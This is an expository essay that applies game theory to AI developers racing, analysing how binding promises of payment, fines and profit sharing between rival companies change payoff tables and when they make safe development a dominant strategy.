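# Can Conditional Payments Between AI Developers Make Safety the Dominant Strategy in a Race?

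## The race, the promise to pay, and what dominance means

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release more capable systems, and safety work slows them down. Testing a system, studying how people might misuse it and delaying its release all take time and money that a rival can spend on getting ahead. A developer may therefore gain by cutting this work whatever its rivals do, even if every developer would prefer that none of them cut it. One possible remedy is for each developer to make a binding promise, before the race begins, to pay the other if the other develops safely. Such a promise is a conduct payment, meaning that it depends only on what the recipient does.

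AI companies commonly worry about their rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable systems so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competing companies soon voiced support. One obstacle, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is a company's reasoning that its own restraint would only let a competitor overtake it. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, makes it possible to state that reasoning precisely and calculate the effect of a promise to pay.

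### The race game

Two developers, A and B, each choose between Safe development, which is slower and more expensive, and Unsafe development, which is faster and riskier. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) presents an early model of this kind, in which higher speed may require skipping safety procedures and an unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. If the two developers are alike, four payoffs describe every outcome. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

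| | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | R, R | L, T |
| **A: Unsafe** | T, L | P, P |

R, a developer's payoff when both are safe, includes an even share of the prize for finishing first, less the cost of the safety work. T is the payoff to a developer that is unsafe while its rival is safe. That developer saves the cost of safety and wins the prize, but runs a risk of disaster. Its safe rival gets L, having paid for safety and lost the race. P is the payoff when both are unsafe. Neither gains a lead, so they still share the prize evenly, and each saves the cost of safety but runs the risk of disaster.

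According to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a careful developer spends time and money on data curation, testing and research into social effects, may lose a first-mover advantage, and forgoes revenue from products it declines to build. They concede that being first may be worth little in some markets, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In that case T falls towards R, and developers have little reason to race.

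A game built for an experiment puts numbers on the letters. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants as rival companies for a race of nine rounds on average. Safe development moved a company forward one step a round and Unsafe development one and a half. The company in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied companies split the prize. Consider only companies that make the same choice in every round:

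- Two safe companies split the prize and earn 1 unit a round, so R = 50 + 9 = 59.
- A safe company facing an unsafe one earns 0.6 a round and no prize, so L = 5.4.
- The unsafe company in that pairing earns 2.4 a round and the whole prize, 121.6 in all. With probability p a setback takes everything, so on average T = 121.6(1 − p).
- Two unsafe companies split the prize and earn 2 a round under the same risk, so P = 68(1 − p).

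The setback in this game harms only a company that cut corners, but a disaster with an advanced AI system might also harm companies that stayed safe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that share the hazard. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stood to gain, so each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Shared hazard lowers L along with T and P, because a developer that stays safe still faces the danger its rival creates. This makes risk a weaker reason to choose Safe.

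Gan also separates the pull of the prize from the effect of the shared hazard. In an illustrative calibration with three laboratories, racing brings a higher probability of catastrophe than a common speed rule would. The contest for the prize explains 65 percent of that difference if full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent. (Both figures average over the order in which one removes the two forces, which matters a good deal.)

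### Equilibrium, dominance and efficiency

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by going to the other shop alone. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one the players will reach.

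A dominant strategy is a choice that is better for a player whatever the others choose. A player that has one does not need to guess what anyone else will do.

An outcome is efficient for the players, who here are only the developers, if no other outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. As Askell and colleagues observe, a price war is bad for the firms that fight it and mostly good for their customers, so efficiency for the players can be a poor guide to the public interest. The four payoffs include harm to the public from an AI disaster only to the extent that the developers are held responsible for it.

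The race game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > L. Unsafe is the dominant strategy because it is better against a safe rival, where T exceeds R, and against an unsafe rival, where P exceeds L. Both developers therefore choose Unsafe and receive P, although each would have received R if both had been safe.

If R exceeds T while P still exceeds L, the race is an assurance game, sometimes called a trust dilemma. Each developer does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual safety is already an equilibrium, but so is mutual unsafety. Safe is not dominant, because a developer that expects its rival to cut corners does better by cutting them too.

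Much depends on how dangerous Unsafe development is. With the payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han use, a rising risk of setback carries the same race through four different games:

| Setback risk p | Order of payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | T > P > R > L | Unsafe is dominant, and both developers earn more than under mutual safety |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | T > R > P > L | Prisoner's dilemma |
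| 0.515 to 0.921 | R > T > P > L | Assurance game |
| Above 0.921 | R > T and L > P | Safe is dominant without any payment |

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar progression in a very different model, where two profit-maximising firms share a risk of disaster and can change speed at any moment. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but restraint is not. When the risk is intermediate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, racing no longer is.

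Researchers disagree about where the real race falls on this scale. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain) is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues, who also study states, find that either game can arise, depending on how harmful the players believe a loss of control would be. They find that the temptation to race is strongest between nearly level rivals, and they think the room for a mutual pause is currently limited. For companies, the prisoner's dilemma seems the safer working assumption, because a company can leave more of the damage to others than a state can.

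The difference between an equilibrium and a dominant strategy comes down to trust. Suppose a developer puts probability q on its rival being safe. In the framework of Askell and colleagues, it chooses Safe if

qR + (1 − q)L > qT + (1 − q)P.

In an assurance game with R = 4, T = 3, L = 0 and P = 1, the developer chooses Safe only if q, the probability it assigns to its rival choosing Safe, is above one half. Where Safe is dominant, the developer chooses it for every value of q, even if it is certain that its rival won't.

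### Two promises that cancel

Economists have long studied paying others to change their conduct. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) considers a farmer whose neighbour's cattle damage the crops, and argues that if bargaining costs nothing, the farmer will pay for a smaller herd whenever the damage exceeds what the extra cattle are worth to their owner. *Understanding Collective Action* (Guttman, 1978) predicts that identical, fully informed people who match one another's contributions to a shared good will reach an efficient level of contributions without coercion. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) finds that when players can make binding promises of payment that depend on what all the players do, the outcome is not always efficient. *Transformations of normal form games by preplay offers for payments among players* (Goranko, 2012) works out how a simpler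 promise, which depends only on the recipient's choice, changes a table of payoffs.

Goranko's example is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 4, T = 5, L = 0 and P = 1. Written as a race with no promises, it looks like this:

| No offer | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unsafe is dominant, and each developer ends with 1. Now A promises to pay B 2 if B is safe. Wherever B is safe, 2 moves from A's payoff to B's:

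| A offers 2 | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 2, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Safe has become dominant for B, which gets 6 instead of 5 if A is safe and 2 instead of 1 if A is not. A's own incentive is exactly what it was: Unsafe still pays A one unit more in either column. So A cuts corners, B does not, and they finish with 3 and 2. That is better for both than 1 each, though well short of 4 each. Goranko shows that the pattern is general. An offer never changes the offerer's ranking of its own choices, because the offerer owes the same amount whichever of them it makes. To give A a reason to be safe, B has to pay. Suppose B makes the matching promise:

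| Both offer 2 | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Safe is now dominant for both developers. When both are safe, each owes the other 2, the debts cancel, and each keeps its original 4. There is a net payment only when exactly one developer is unsafe, and it goes to the safe one. Conduct payments are side payments, so they redistribute the combined payoff in each cell without changing it.

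The same steps work for any race game. Let each developer promise x to the other:

| Both offer x | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | R, R | L + x, T − x |
| **A: Unsafe** | T − x, L + x | P, P |

If B is safe, A gets R from choosing Safe and T − x from choosing Unsafe, so A prefers Safe when x > T − R. If B is unsafe, A gets L + x from Safe and P from Unsafe, so A prefers Safe when x > P − L. The same conditions apply to B. Equal conduct payments therefore make Safe dominant for both developers when x exceeds both T − R and P − L.

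T − R is what a developer gains by being unsafe when its rival is safe, and P − L is what it gains by being unsafe when its rival is unsafe too. In Goranko's example both gaps are 1, so any payment above 1 would have been enough to make Safe dominant. Goranko and Turrini (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*, give a second dilemma in which P is 3 and the other payoffs are the same, so T − R is still 1 but P − L is 3. With payments of 2, a developer does better by being safe if its rival is safe (Safe earns 4, Unsafe 3), but it still does better by being unsafe if its rival is unsafe (Safe earns 2, Unsafe 3). These payments turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual unsafety is still an equilibrium. Safe becomes dominant only when the payment rises above 3.

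A payment exactly equal to the larger gap produces a tie. Jackson and Wilkie give the example of a game of contributions to a shared good in which R = 2, T = 4, L = −1 and P = 0. Payments of 2 make contributing an equilibrium, but a player whose partner contributes earns 2 whether or not they contribute themselves. A slightly larger payment breaks the tie in favor of contributing.

The condition does not compare R with P, so large enough promises would make Safe dominant even where both developers earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, as in the lowest-risk row of the experiment's payoffs. In that case, they would have no reason to sign. Goranko's analysis deliberately leaves aside why players would make offers at all, which is a harder problem than calculating the payments needed.

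### What the promises presuppose

The promises must be binding, because otherwise A would do best to let B act safely and then keep the money. Goranko assumes that nobody can withdraw an offer. The recipient can still choose either action, but gets the money only if it chooses the one the offer rewards. Goranko and Turrini leave enforcement to a legal contract or a trusted third party. Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, relies instead on repeated dealings, in which nobody believes the next offer from a person who broke the last one. This gives little protection in a race that one developer might win permanently.

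Someone must also be able to verify what each developer did. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a third party such as a court can observe every action, and that all the players know the payoffs. Both assumptions fit one of their examples, in which a donor matches other people's gifts to a public radio station. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory tested a model properly, and the developers would need at least rough estimates of T, L and P to know how much to promise.

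The payoffs must also be at least partly transferable. Goranko and Turrini remark that the prisoners in the original story don't meet this condition, because one prisoner cannot serve the other's sentence. Companies can transfer profits as money, but survival cannot be transferred. *The Manhattan Trap* objects that no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. This objection has less force for companies, because the payment only has to outweigh what a developer gains by choosing Unsafe, not compensate for a catastrophe. Each developer must therefore be able to pay more than the larger of the two gaps.

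## Which payoff tables conduct payments can produce

Developers could promise each other different sums for different actions, and several promises could apply at once. Goranko works out exactly which payoff tables such promises can produce. Developers with enough money can make some changes to the original table, but other changes are impossible however much they promise.

### The theorem

Give A one action for each row of the table and B one for each column. Let a(j) be the amount that A promises B for taking action j, and b(i) the amount that B promises A for taking action i. If A plays row i and B plays column j, A receives b(i) and owes a(j), so A's payoff in that cell changes by

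c(i, j) = b(i) − a(j).

Each payment changes A's and B's payoffs by equal and opposite amounts. Every change in A's payoff is thus an amount that depends on A's row minus an amount that depends on B's column. These changes add up, so the order in which the developers make their promises does not affect the final table.

According to Goranko's main theorem, conduct payments can turn one table into another of the same size if and only if the new table meets two conditions:

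1. **Totals.** The two payoffs in each cell have the same sum as before.
2. **Diagonals.** In every two-by-two block of cells, the changes in A's payoff have the same sum along both diagonals. For the first two rows and columns, c(1, 1) + c(2, 2) = c(1, 2) + c(2, 1).

Both conditions are necessary. The totals stay the same because every payment goes from one developer to the other. Each diagonal has one cell in each row and one in each column, so the changes along either diagonal add up to b(1) + b(2) − a(1) − a(2).

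The conditions are also sufficient, because the payments for any proposed table that meets them can be read off its first row and first column. Let a(1) = 0, b(i) = c(i, 1) and a(j) = c(1, 1) − c(1, j). These payments produce the right changes in the first row and first column. In any other cell they produce c(i, 1) + c(1, j) − c(1, 1), which equals c(i, j) by the diagonal condition. If any payment is negative, adding the same large enough constant to every payment on both sides makes them all positive. This doesn't change the table, because A receives more and owes more by the same amount in every cell.

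Goranko tries the theorem on a small game whose actions have no particular meaning. One of the two proposed tables below is reachable and the other is not:

| Cell | Original | Reachable | Unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 0, 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both proposed tables keep the totals of 8, 5, 3 and 2. In the reachable table, A's payoffs change by −2, +2, −3 and +1, and the changes on each diagonal add up to −1. For example, A can produce this table with B by offering 4 for column 1 while B offers 2 for row 1 and 1 for row 2. In the unreachable table, the last change is 0 instead of +1, so the diagonals add up to −2 and −1. No promises can produce this table because the two sums differ.

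### Fines

A conduct payment rewards an action, but developers might prefer to penalise cutting corners. Goranko shows how to build a fine out of rewards. Take the dilemma with R = 4, T = 5, L = 0 and P = 1, and suppose the aim is to fine B 2 for being unsafe. A promises B 2 for being safe, and B promises A 2 whatever A does. If B is safe, the two debts cancel. If B is unsafe, only B's debt remains:

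| B pays a fine of 2 if unsafe | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 5, 0 | 3, −1 |

Safe is dominant for B by a margin of 1, as it would be with a reward of 2, but B's payoff is 2 lower in every cell. A cannot impose this fine alone, because it works only if B promises the unconditional payment.

Suppose each developer agrees to pay the other a fine of 2 if it is unsafe. When both are unsafe the fines cancel, and when only one is unsafe it pays its safe rival 2. Mutual rewards of 2 produce the same payoff table, so the developers could write the deal as rewards or fines without changing anyone's incentives. The wording would affect only whether the debts that cancel arise when both are safe or when both are unsafe.

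Goranko and Turrini point out that a player who regrets an offer but cannot withdraw it can restore the recipient's original incentives by offering the same sum for each of the recipient's other actions. The player then owes the money whatever the recipient does, and can undo the offer completely only if the recipient agrees to pay the money back.

### How much the developers can choose

If A has n actions and B has m, there are n + m possible promises. Adding the same constant to all of them changes no payoffs, so only n + m − 1 numbers are free. A second theorem of Goranko's shows that A's new payoffs along one row and one column determine the rest of the table. The diagonal condition gives A's remaining payoffs, and the totals give B's.

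In the two-by-two race, the developers can choose three of A's four payoffs, and those three determine the fourth. Suppose that, in the same dilemma, they want A to get 4 when both are safe, 3 when A alone is safe and 2 when A alone is unsafe. These payoffs differ from the original ones by 0, +3 and −3, so the fourth change has to be 0 and A still gets 1 when both are unsafe. The developers cannot also lower that payoff to make mutual unsafety less attractive.

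Real developers have more than two options, since they can test more or less thoroughly and move faster or slower. The theorem covers tables of any size, but the payoffs that aren't chosen directly can leave a developer worse off. In Goranko's example with four rows and three columns, fixing six of A's payoffs determines the other six. In one of the resulting cells, B's payoff falls from 2 to −8.

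With N developers, the payments adjust each developer's payoff by what the others pay it for its own action, minus what it owes them for theirs. Goranko's theorem for this case again requires the payoffs in each cell to keep the same total. It also requires that when one developer switches between two given actions, the adjustment to each developer's payoff changes by the same amount whatever the remaining developers do. One cell and the cells that differ from it in a single developer's action therefore determine the whole table, so four of the eight cells are enough for three developers with two actions each.

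Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, study payments between players that depend only on the recipient's conduct. This restriction keeps contracts short because the number of payments grows far more slowly with the number of players than it would if payments depended on what everyone does. Ten developers could reward one another for being safe with at most 90 promises, whereas terms that depended on everyone's conduct would have to cover 1,024 combinations of safe and unsafe choices.

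### What payments can achieve

With no limit on the size of offers, the developers can make any outcome a strictly dominant equilibrium, meaning that each developer's action in it is strictly better for it than any alternative, whatever the other does. To do this, each promises the other a payment for taking that action that exceeds the most the other could gain by doing something else. The difference between the two payments determines how they divide the total payoff from that outcome, and they can choose any division that leaves neither with a negative payoff.

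An extreme division shows how far this goes. In the dilemma with R = 4, T = 5, L = 0 and P = 1, let A promise 2 and B promise 6, each for the other's being safe:

| A offers 2, B offers 6 | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 8, 0 | 6, −1 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Safe is strictly dominant for both developers, and A receives the entire joint payoff of 8 from mutual safety. B gets nothing, although it would have received 1 without any promises. B still chooses Safe because its promise already binds it and being unsafe would leave it worse off. Safe's dominance once the promises are in place therefore does not show that both developers would have agreed to them.

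The theorem doesn't favor safety over any other outcome either. B could promise A 2.5 for being safe and then race ahead itself, leaving each with 2.5. In an assurance game, large enough payments for being unsafe would make Unsafe dominant. Goranko and Turrini list bribery, kickbacks and collusion among the situations their model describes. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) makes a similar point about firms that restrict output to keep prices high. These firms are cooperating in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma, but they harm their customers.

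The model puts no limit on offers because this simplifies the mathematics, but Goranko notes that a rational player would never offer more than the largest payoff in the game.

### What no payment can achieve

Payments between the two developers cannot raise their combined payoff in any cell of the table. If mutual safety is worth 8 to them together, it is still worth 8 whatever payments they promise each other. So if the risk is so low that the developers earn more when both are unsafe, payments that made Safe dominant would leave at least one of them worse off. Compensating both would require money from outside.

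**Changing a single cell.** Suppose A promises to compensate B if A is unsafe while B is safe, and B promises nothing. In the same dilemma, compensation of 2 would change only that cell, from 5, 0 to 3, 2. Conduct payments cannot produce this change because they add equal amounts to both diagonals, and changing one cell affects only one diagonal. The promise depends on both A's and B's actions, which makes it a joint-outcome payment.

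If B promises the same compensation in return, the cell where B alone is unsafe changes from 0, 5 to 2, 3. A's payoffs then change by +2 and −2 along one diagonal and stay the same along the other. The changes add up to zero on both diagonals, so conduct payments can produce this table. It is again the table that results when each developer offers the other 2 for being safe.

**Turning a zero-sum game into anything else.** In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A race would be like this if the developers cared only about being ahead of each other, for example with T = 1, L = −1 and R = P = 0. Payments above 1 would make Safe dominant for both, but each would end up with 0, the same as under mutual unsafety, so neither would gain by signing. The developers benefit from a deal only if they both lose something they value by racing, such as money, time or their own survival.

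**Changing one's own ranking of actions.** A developer's own promises cancel out when it compares its options, and Liu and colleagues also build this into their definition of a stable outcome. A developer therefore cannot use conduct payments to prove its own good intentions. To commit to paying its rival if it cuts corners itself, it needs the kind of fine described above, in which the rival also makes a promise.

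### The gap that payments leave alone

Safe development can be more or less attractive to a developer depending on what its rival does. If B is safe, A gains R − T by being safe instead of unsafe. If B is unsafe, A gains L − P. Both are negative in a prisoner's dilemma. When B promises A a payment of x for being safe, A's gain rises to R − T + x in one case and L − P + x in the other. The difference between them is

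(R − T + x) − (L − P + x) = R + P − T − L.

The payment cancels out, and A's own promises do not enter the calculation. Conduct payments change the incentive to be safe by the same amount whether the rival is safe or unsafe, so they cannot change the gap between those two incentives. In a two-by-two game, this is equivalent to the diagonal condition. A table is reachable exactly when every total and the value of R + P − T − L, calculated from A's payoffs, are the same as before.

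Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, defines this quantity as the effect of one player's action on another player's incentive. When a rival is safe, a developer has more reason to be safe if the quantity is positive (strategic complements) and less reason if it is negative (strategic substitutes). Neary observes that swapping the names of one player's actions in a two-player game can turn complements into substitutes, but this changes only the description of the game. As long as Safe means the same thing for both developers, no exchange of conduct payments can change the sign.

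The quantity also determines what happens as payments grow. The distance between the two thresholds that a payment must pass to make Safe dominant, T − R and P − L, is the size of R + P − T − L, so the developers cannot bring the thresholds closer together by paying each other. Three prisoner's dilemmas show the possibilities:

| R, T, L, P | T − R | P − L | R + P − T − L | Effect of equal payments between the thresholds |
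|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No such payments |
| 4, 5, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Both safe or both unsafe |
| 3, 5, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Exactly one developer safe |

In the top row the quantity is zero, so a developer gives up the same amount by being safe whatever its rival does. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, call this property equal gains from switching. It holds when each player can give up a fixed amount to provide the other with a fixed benefit. They stress that a prisoner's dilemma need not have this property, and their counterexample is the bottom row.

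With R = 4, T = 5, L = 0 and P = 3, the quantity is positive, and payments between 1 and 3 only turn the dilemma into an assurance game. A payment above 1 is enough to make safety the better choice when the rival is safe. But a conduct payment depends only on what the recipient does, so it cannot be larger when the rival is unsafe. To make safety dominant, the rival therefore has to offer more than 3 whether or not it is safe itself.

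A negative quantity leads to a different intermediate game. With R = 3, T = 5, L = 0 and P = 1, let each developer promise the other 1.5:

| Both offer 1.5 | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If A expects B to be safe, A gets 3.5 by racing and 3 by being safe. If A expects B to race, A gets 1.5 by being safe and 1 by racing. There are two equilibria in which each developer settles on one action. Exactly one developer is safe in each, and both developers would prefer to be the one that races. Payments that are too small can therefore leave the developers in conflict over which of them should be safe. A payment above 2 removes this conflict because being safe is then better for each developer whatever the other does.

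When developers have unequal payoffs, each has its own fixed quantity. In one game that Charness and colleagues use, player 1 has R = 40, T = 52, L = 8 and P = 28, so the quantity is 8. Suppose player 1 promises 12 and player 2 promises 16. Player 1's payoffs become R = 44, T = 40, L = 24 and P = 28, and the quantity is still 8. The 16 that player 1 receives for cooperating is above its lower threshold of 12 but below its upper one of 20. The 12 that player 2 receives also falls between that player's two thresholds, so the result is an assurance game. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian, which Charness and colleagues discuss, the quantity is 0 for both players, so payments only one unit above the thresholds make cooperation dominant.

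In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han use, the quantity is 53.6 times the risk of a setback when each company makes the same choice in every round. It is never negative, and it grows with the risk because a lone winner loses more from a setback than a company that shares the prize. A higher risk lowers both thresholds in this race but also moves them further apart, so more of the possible payments leave the companies in an assurance game, where safety still depends on trust.

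With more than two developers, one can list a developer's gain from being safe when none of the others is safe, when one is, and so on. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) calls this list a gain sequence. In one of its examples, some players keep contributing to a shared good only while enough others do. A player's contribution matters most when it brings the group up to the required number. Promised payments for contributing would raise every entry in the sequence equally, so contributing would still be most attractive at that point. Neary proves that if the actions are substitutes, a game among three players who all affect one another may have no equilibrium in which each settles on a single action. Payments large enough to make Safe dominant for everyone would create such an equilibrium.

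### Disasters and outsiders

Conduct payments redistribute the developers' payoffs but don't make any given course of action less dangerous. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a company's risk of a setback depends on the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, so a company that did so in half of them faces half the maximum risk. Promises of payment would reduce the risk in this game only if they led the companies to choose Safe more often.

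The choice of which action to reward therefore matters. In Gan's model, laboratories divide their computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Gan calculates the effect of requiring every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent while leaving it free to choose its own speed. The laboratories speed up, raising the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, whereas a shared rule on speed would cut it to about 4 percent with the same safety share. Gan models a requirement rather than payments, but a promise to reward only a higher safety share would leave laboratories equally free to speed up.

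The calculation does not include harm to outsiders. If two races have the same payoff table but an AI disaster would harm the public far more in one than in the other, the same payments make Safe dominant in both, and the developers have the same reason to offer them.

Even perfect cooperation between developers would not solve this problem. Gan calculates the single research share that would maximize three laboratories' joint payoff. At that share, they would develop far more slowly than in a race, but in the baseline calibration they would still accept a 6 percent chance of catastrophe because delay costs them money. Their joint payoff excludes consumers' gains from AI and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

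## What other kinds of payment add

A conduct payment depends only on what its recipient does, which causes most of its limits. Payments could instead depend on what both developers do, or on how much they earn, and the money could come from someone outside the race. Each arrangement removes some of the limits in Goranko's theorem and needs different evidence to determine who owes what.

### Payments that depend on both developers

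Jackson and Wilkie let each player promise a separate sum for every combination of actions. In each cell, A's payoff changes by what B promised A for that cell minus what A promised B. The payments in one cell don't restrict those in another, so the diagonal condition no longer applies, and the developers can divide each cell's total however they like but can't change it.

These joint-outcome payments allow the one-sided fine that conduct payments cannot produce. In the dilemma with R = 4, T = 5, L = 0 and P = 1, a fine of 2 on A alone gives this table:

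| A pays 2 if it alone is unsafe | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now wants to match B's choice, while B wants to do the opposite of A. One of them always has a reason to switch, so there is no equilibrium in which each settles on one action. In the only equilibrium, each developer is safe with probability one half, and on average A gets 2 and B gets 3. That is better for both than 1 each, but they are both safe only a quarter of the time.

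Because conduct payments can reproduce equal fines on both sides, joint-outcome payments add little when the developers are alike and treat each other equally. They are more useful when the developers differ. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) gives a dilemma in which mutual safety is worth 7 to A and 5 to B, and mutual unsafety is worth 3 and 2. If only one developer is unsafe, it gets 9, and the safe one gets 2 if it is A or 1 if it is B. So when its rival is safe, A gains 2 by being unsafe, and B gains 4. Fining a developer only when it alone is unsafe, 3 for A and 5 for B, makes Safe dominant for both and leaves the payoffs from mutual safety at 7 and 5. Conduct payments of the same sizes, 3 to A and 5 to B, also make Safe dominant, but they don't cancel when both are safe, so A ends with 5 and B with 7. To keep the original division, each would have to promise the other 5.

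A developer can also bind itself without its rival's help by promising to pay whenever it is unsafe. Jackson and Wilkie compare this to posting a bond, and note that a court might not enforce it because the other side gives nothing in return. Posting a bond alone can also hurt the developer that does it. If A posts a bond of 2 in the first dilemma, Safe becomes dominant for A, but B still gains by racing and A ends with 0.

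To settle a joint-outcome payment, a court must know what both developers did. A developer that promises one must therefore open its own work to inspection, whereas a conduct payment requires evidence only about the recipient.

### Sharing the profits

Under profit sharing, each developer keeps a fraction s of whatever it earns and gives the rest to its rival. Suppose B is safe. If A is safe too, the transfers cancel and A has R. If A is unsafe, it keeps sT and receives (1 − s)L. A therefore prefers Safe when R > sT + (1 − s)L, or

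s < (R − L)/(T − L).

If B is unsafe, A gets sL + (1 − s)T by being safe and P by being unsafe, so it prefers Safe when

s < (T − P)/(T − L).

Safe is dominant when s is below both fractions. With R = 4, T = 5, L = 0 and P = 1, both equal 4/5, so each developer must keep less than 80 percent. If each keeps 70 percent, a developer that alone is unsafe gets 3.5 and its safe rival gets 1.5:

| Each keeps 70% | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
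|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Between identical developers, this is the same table that mutual conduct payments would produce if each were (1 − s)(T − L), which is 1.5 here. Unlike conduct payments, this contract does not have to define safety, and nobody has to verify that a developer was safe. An accountant only has to establish what each developer earned. The accounts must include the cost of safety work, because if the developers shared only their revenue, each would bear the whole cost of its own caution.

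Now let P be 3 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The first fraction is still 80 percent, but the second falls to 40 percent. Even equal sharing is no longer enough:

| Each keeps 50% | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

With equal shares, each developer gets half of the combined payoff, so it will choose safe against an unsafe rival only if doing so raises the total. That requires T + L to exceed 2P, but here T + L is 5 and 2P is 6. Safe becomes dominant only if each developer hands over more than 60 percent of its payoff, which would give it a larger stake in its rival's success than in its own.

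The race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment has the same feature. For companies that make the same choice in every round, T + L is below 2P whenever the setback risk is below 0.625, which includes every risk level at which the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The prize is worth the same to the pair whether one or both are unsafe, but together they earn less during the race if only one slows down. At those risk levels, each company would have to hand over more than half of its earnings. The threshold is between 51 and 54 percent.

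### How much each player can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) turn this threshold into a measure of how hard it is to cooperate. A game's self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation is dominant. (At exactly that share they are indifferent, as in the 80 percent example.)

They define a social dilemma by three conditions:

1. The group's total payoff rises whenever a player switches to cooperation, whatever the others do.
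2. Each player can do better for itself by defecting. In a strict dilemma this is always so, and in a partial one it depends on what the others do.
3. Everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The first condition guarantees that equal sharing works. If each of n players keeps 1/n of its rewards and divides the rest equally among the others, everyone receives the average payoff, so everyone wants the total to be as large as possible. The dilemma with P = 3 fails this condition because one developer's switch from Unsafe to Safe can lower the total from 6 to 5. Willis and colleagues regard such games as a social dilemma combined with a coordination problem. That classification is reasonable, but a real race could have these payoffs, and the guarantee would not cover it.

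Willis and colleagues let each player give a different fraction of its rewards to each of the others, instead of sharing equally with everyone. They use a linear program to maximize the share kept by whichever player keeps least, while ensuring that no player gains by defecting, whatever the others choose. In an irregular game with three players, this raises the share that everyone can keep from about 36 to 49 percent. The calculation took 0.02 seconds on a laptop for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17, because the number of combinations of choices doubles with each added player.

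How the threshold changes with the number of players depends on who affects whom. In one family of games, a player gains d by defecting and, by cooperating, provides a benefit c that either goes to a single neighbor in a ring or is split equally among everyone else. With c = 4 and d = 1, the two-player game is the dilemma with R = 4, T = 5, L = 0 and P = 1. The formulas of Willis and colleagues then give these limits:

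| Players | Benefit split among everyone else | Benefit goes to one neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 80% |
| 6 | 44% | 80% |
| 10 | 31% | 80% |

When the benefit is split, no other player gains much from one player's cooperation, so the players must pool most of their rewards to make cooperation worthwhile. In the ring, each player needs to share only with the one neighbor whose conduct affects it. In a third, intermediate game, every player affects every other, but the effect halves with each step of distance. With the same c and d, the share of their rewards that players can keep falls towards 50 percent as the number of players grows and then stays there. A race for a single prize seems closer to the first column, since one developer's speed affects all of its rivals.

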